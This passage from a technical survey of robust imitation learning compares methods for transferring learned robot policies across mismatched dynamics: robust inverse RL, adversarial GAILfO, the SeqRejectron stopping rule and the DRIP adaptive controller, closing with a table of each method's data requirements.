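Demonstrations may be available from only one environment while the learner can practise in another. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study this case. Their learner infers a reward from the expert's state frequencies and looks for a policy that reproduces those frequencies in its own environment. Let ρ' be the largest TV distance between the two environments' kernels, and R the largest absolute reward per step. Compared with learning from an expert in its own environment, the learner loses at most

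2γρ'R / (1 − γ)²

in total discounted reward. (The published formula uses the summed absolute difference between the kernels, which is twice the TV distance.)

This equals the occupancy lemma's bound, γρ'/(1 − γ), multiplied by 2R/(1 − γ), the largest possible gap in total reward. It therefore becomes uninformative at the same point as the lemma and gives no useful limit when friction changes in a deterministic simulator.

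To protect against such a mismatch, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that tries to make it do badly, which stands in for unfavourable dynamics. At each step, the learner's action takes effect with probability α and the opponent's with probability 1 − α. A second paper, *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022), extended the idea to simulated robots as Robust GAILfO. The demonstrations come from the deployment environment but record only states, and the learner practises in a simulator with the wrong mass or friction.

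The opponent represents a set of altered kernels. Each gives weight α to the simulator's usual next state and the remaining weight to next states that other actions would have produced. The theory requires this set to contain the real kernel. In a deterministic simulator with the wrong friction, no α above 0 meets this requirement, for the same reason that no kernel radius below 1 covers a change in friction. The experiments used α from 0.9 to 1, so the theory doesn't cover them.

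The robustness more likely comes from practice at recovering, which DRBC does not provide. The opponent pushes the robot off course, so the learner has to recover from states it would not otherwise have visited.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each. The simulators' mass or joint friction ranged from half to twice the real value. With a suitable α, the learned policies transferred better than those of the same method without an opponent. However, Viano and colleagues chose the best α for each mismatch from a range that included 1, which removes the opponent. If they compared these values in the deployment environment, the robust version could hardly do worse than the ordinary one. For a separate grid-world task, they report checking that the selection introduced no bias. They also warn that an opponent that acts too often makes the learner overly cautious.

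### Stopping when the data no longer settle the action

Goel and colleagues' method, SeqRejectron, returns a policy and a rule for when to stop, so the policy doesn't have to act everywhere. It uses the original demonstrations and recordings of the same expert in the new environment. These recordings show states but not actions. Dashcam footage, for example, shows where a driver went but not the steering commands.

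The resulting policy has to be complete and sound. It is complete if it rarely stops in the original environment, which rules out a policy that always stops and is therefore sound but useless. It is sound if, in the new environment, the cost it accumulates before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule. Without the soundness requirement, a policy that never stops would qualify as complete despite being unsafe.

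For deterministic policies, the method first finds all policies in the learner's class that reproduce every recorded action. It selects one to control the robot and a few others as validators. At each step, it compares the actions these policies output for the current state and stops the robot at the first disagreement.

In the earlier linear example with three features, the parameters (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1, 0) both fit the recordings, but in the third state they give the actions 1/3 and 1. If one set of parameters controls the robot and the other is a validator, the robot stops in that state.

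If every policy that fits the data were a validator, the learner would stop constantly, even in the original environment, because a large class usually contains some fitting policy that disagrees in the next state. With too few validators, the learner might depart from the expert unnoticed. The recordings from the new environment help to find a suitable set. For each fitting policy and each recorded run, the program can compute from the states alone when that policy would first disagree with the one in control.

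A symmetry argument shows that a small set is enough. If K validators and one further policy, the challenger, are drawn independently from the same distribution, the challenger is the first to disagree with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The minimax theorem then implies that some way of drawing validators achieves this bound, on average over the recorded runs, against every fitting policy, including the expert's if the learner's class contains it. With nine validators, on average at most 10% of the recorded runs would have the policy in control depart from the expert before any validator disagreed.

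Goel and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for new runs. With n recorded runs from each environment and |Π| policies in the class, both the stopping rate in the original environment and the excess cost in the new one shrink roughly as

√(log|Π| / n).

The excess cost here is expressed as a fraction of a run's largest possible cost. The formula doesn't include run length, although longer runs can raise that maximum or require a larger class. Applying a separate stopping test at each step would multiply the required number of runs by the square of the run length, a factor of a million for 1,000 steps.

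The theorem's constants are large, however. For a class of a million policies, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1 for validators that react too late, it uses up to 140 validators. With about 39,000 runs from each environment, it guarantees a stopping rate of at most 10% and an excess cost of at most 35% of the maximum. By comparison, the hopper recording in the DRBC tests was equivalent to two runs.

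Exact agreement is also a poor test for continuous torques. If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the guarantee is weaker the more likely it is that even the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in a run. For torques that must match exactly, this probability is close to 1, so the bound is uninformative. Another version of the method handles policies that assign a probability to each action. It adds up the differences between these probabilities over the run and stops when the total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues prove that an error of ε can then require on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples, compared with 1/ε² in the deterministic case.

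Neither version guarantees that the policy will do much in the new environment. It may stop immediately, and Goel and colleagues bound how often it stops there only if the shift is small in TV distance. Stopping must also be safe, as it is for a car that can pull over but not for a hopper in mid-air, which would fall. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a policy that hands control to the expert instead of stopping, and bound the cost of the whole run.

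A test in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, used a simplified version of the method with 30 labelled runs in calm conditions and 30 unlabelled runs with wind and a stronger initial push. Instead of using the construction from the proof, the test sampled policies that roughly fit the data and picked three validators that disagreed strongly with the learner on the windy runs. Over 20 trials with a suitable threshold, the policy rarely handed over to the expert in calm conditions but did so reliably in the wind. As hand-overs became less frequent, the cost approached that of plain cloning. The expert completed the landing after each hand-over, so the test provides evidence that the method detects unfamiliar conditions but doesn't show whether the learned policy can handle them.

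### An adaptive controller beneath the policy

The 2025 control paper *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* describes DRIP (distributionally robust imitation policy). This method leaves the learned policy unchanged and corrects the robot's response to commands, so that the expert's original actions remain suitable.

An adaptive controller runs beneath the policy. It predicts the next state from a model of the nominal robot, compares the prediction with the measured state and treats the difference as a disturbance. After filtering out rapid fluctuations, it subtracts its estimate of the disturbance from the command.

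A simplified version without the filter works in the lean-angle example. Suppose stronger gravity adds 0.35x to the lean at each step, so that

xₜ₊₁ = 1.55 xₜ + uₜ.

With the expert's rule, u = −0.5x, the lean now grows by 5% per step. The controller expects 1.2x + u, measures an excess of 0.35x and subtracts it from the next command:

uₜ = −0.5 xₜ − 0.35 xₜ₋₁.

The lean now shrinks by about 41% per step on average. The scheme also works with motors at 30% strength, because the missing torque appears as a disturbance and the controller pushes harder to make up for it. In that case, the lean shrinks by about 8% per step.

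DRIP limits the total imitation gap. This is the largest expected distance, at any time during a run, between the state of the disturbed robot and the state of the expert in the undisturbed model. By the triangle inequality,

total gap ≤ ρ_policy + ρ_disturbance.

The first term covers the difference between the learned policy and the expert when there is no disturbance, and it shrinks as (log n)/n, where n is the number of expert runs. The second covers the part of the disturbance that the controller fails to cancel, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. To keep the first term small, DRIP uses Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL), which matches both the expert's actions and the rates at which they change with the state.

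In return, the user has to know the equations of the robot's nominal system, how commands enter them, and limits on how strongly the disturbances can grow with the state. The method also requires any two runs under the expert to converge at a known rate. The hopper violates this condition, because a run in which it falls doesn't converge with one in which it stays upright.

The guarantee covers disturbances that depend on the time and the state but not on the command, so it doesn't cover weak motors, although the correction happened to work in the lean example. The controller can cancel a disturbance only in directions the motors can push. For instance, joint torques can't hold a hopper up against stronger gravity while it is in the air.

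The paper's simulation uses an artificial four-dimensional system, with 20 expert runs for training and 100 test runs. Without disturbances, the learned policy behaved as predicted. With drift and random noise, the system became unstable. Adding the adaptive controller stabilised it and kept the imitation gap bounded. The simulation does not include BC or DRBC, so it does not show how the whole method compares with robust cloning.

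Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add a robust training loss to this design. Training minimises the worst expected error in the action and in its rate of change over all distributions of states within a fixed Wasserstein distance of each recorded state.

This requires the expert's actions at unrecorded states, the missing labels that were an obstacle to a Wasserstein version of DRBC. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan extrapolate them from a recorded state x to a nearby state y:

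π*(y) ≈ π*(x) + J(x)(y − x).

Here π* is the expert's policy, and J(x) contains the rates at which its actions change with the state. These rates are easy to calculate if the expert is a computer program, but recordings of a human don't contain them. The approximation also gets worse with distance from the demonstrations, so it can't supply actions for states far from them.

Another term in the loss penalises the policy when its predicted next state comes too close to an unsafe region. The required margin grows with the Wasserstein radius. For two boundaries and an allowed risk of 10%, the margin is about 4.5 times the radius.

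Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that learned from ten expert runs to fly in a circle of radius 0.8. The unsafe region began at 0.8 in each of two directions. Plain TaSIL followed the circle without disturbances but deviated from it when there were disturbances. The adaptive controller brought the drone closer to the circle again. The drone entered the unsafe region in all three cases. It stayed out only when they combined the controller with the robust loss and the safety penalty.

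The penalty is the more likely reason for this success, because the drone had entered the unsafe region even when it copied the expert well in calm conditions. A run with the robust loss but without the penalty would show what the loss contributes. The radius was also chosen by trial and error, because its theoretical value depends on the trained policy, which is not available before training. The simulation therefore does not test a certified limit.

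### When only the original demonstrations exist

The table lists what a user has to supply for each method.

| Method | Recordings | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DRBC | States and actions from the original environment | A radius |
| RIME | States and actions from an expert in each of several environments | Practice in all of these environments |
| Robust inverse reinforcement learning | States from the expert's environment | Practice in the learner's own environment |
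| Robust GAILfO | States from the deployment environment | An approximate simulator and a few trials to choose α |
| SeqRejectron | States and actions from the original environment, states from the new one | A safe way to stop or hand over |
| DRIP and its 2026 extension | States and actions, with the expert's rates of change | A model of the robot and limits on the disturbances |

DRBC can be used when only the original recordings are available. The expert may have left or the machine may no longer exist, and nobody may have observed the new environment or built a simulator. Plain BC and limiting how sharply the policy reacts also need only the recordings. Without data from the new environment, the user can't measure which of these methods works best there.

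A simple stopping rule is to train several policies from different random starting weights and stop the robot when their actions differ too much. Goel and colleagues point out that the thresholds in such methods are usually heuristic.

Even a simulator that reproduces only the original environment provides more options, because a learner can practise against an opponent in it. If the user also knows the task's reward and can vary the simulated physics, imitation may be unnecessary. Goel and colleagues describe training across many simulated conditions, known as domain randomisation, as the dominant way to prepare robots for the gap between simulation and reality.

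Some of these methods can be combined with DRBC. SeqRejectron can use any base policy that reproduces all the recorded actions, including one trained with DRBC. An adaptive controller can run beneath a DRBC policy if the user has a model of the robot, but DRIP's limit on the policy's share of the imitation gap applies only to policies trained with TaSIL.
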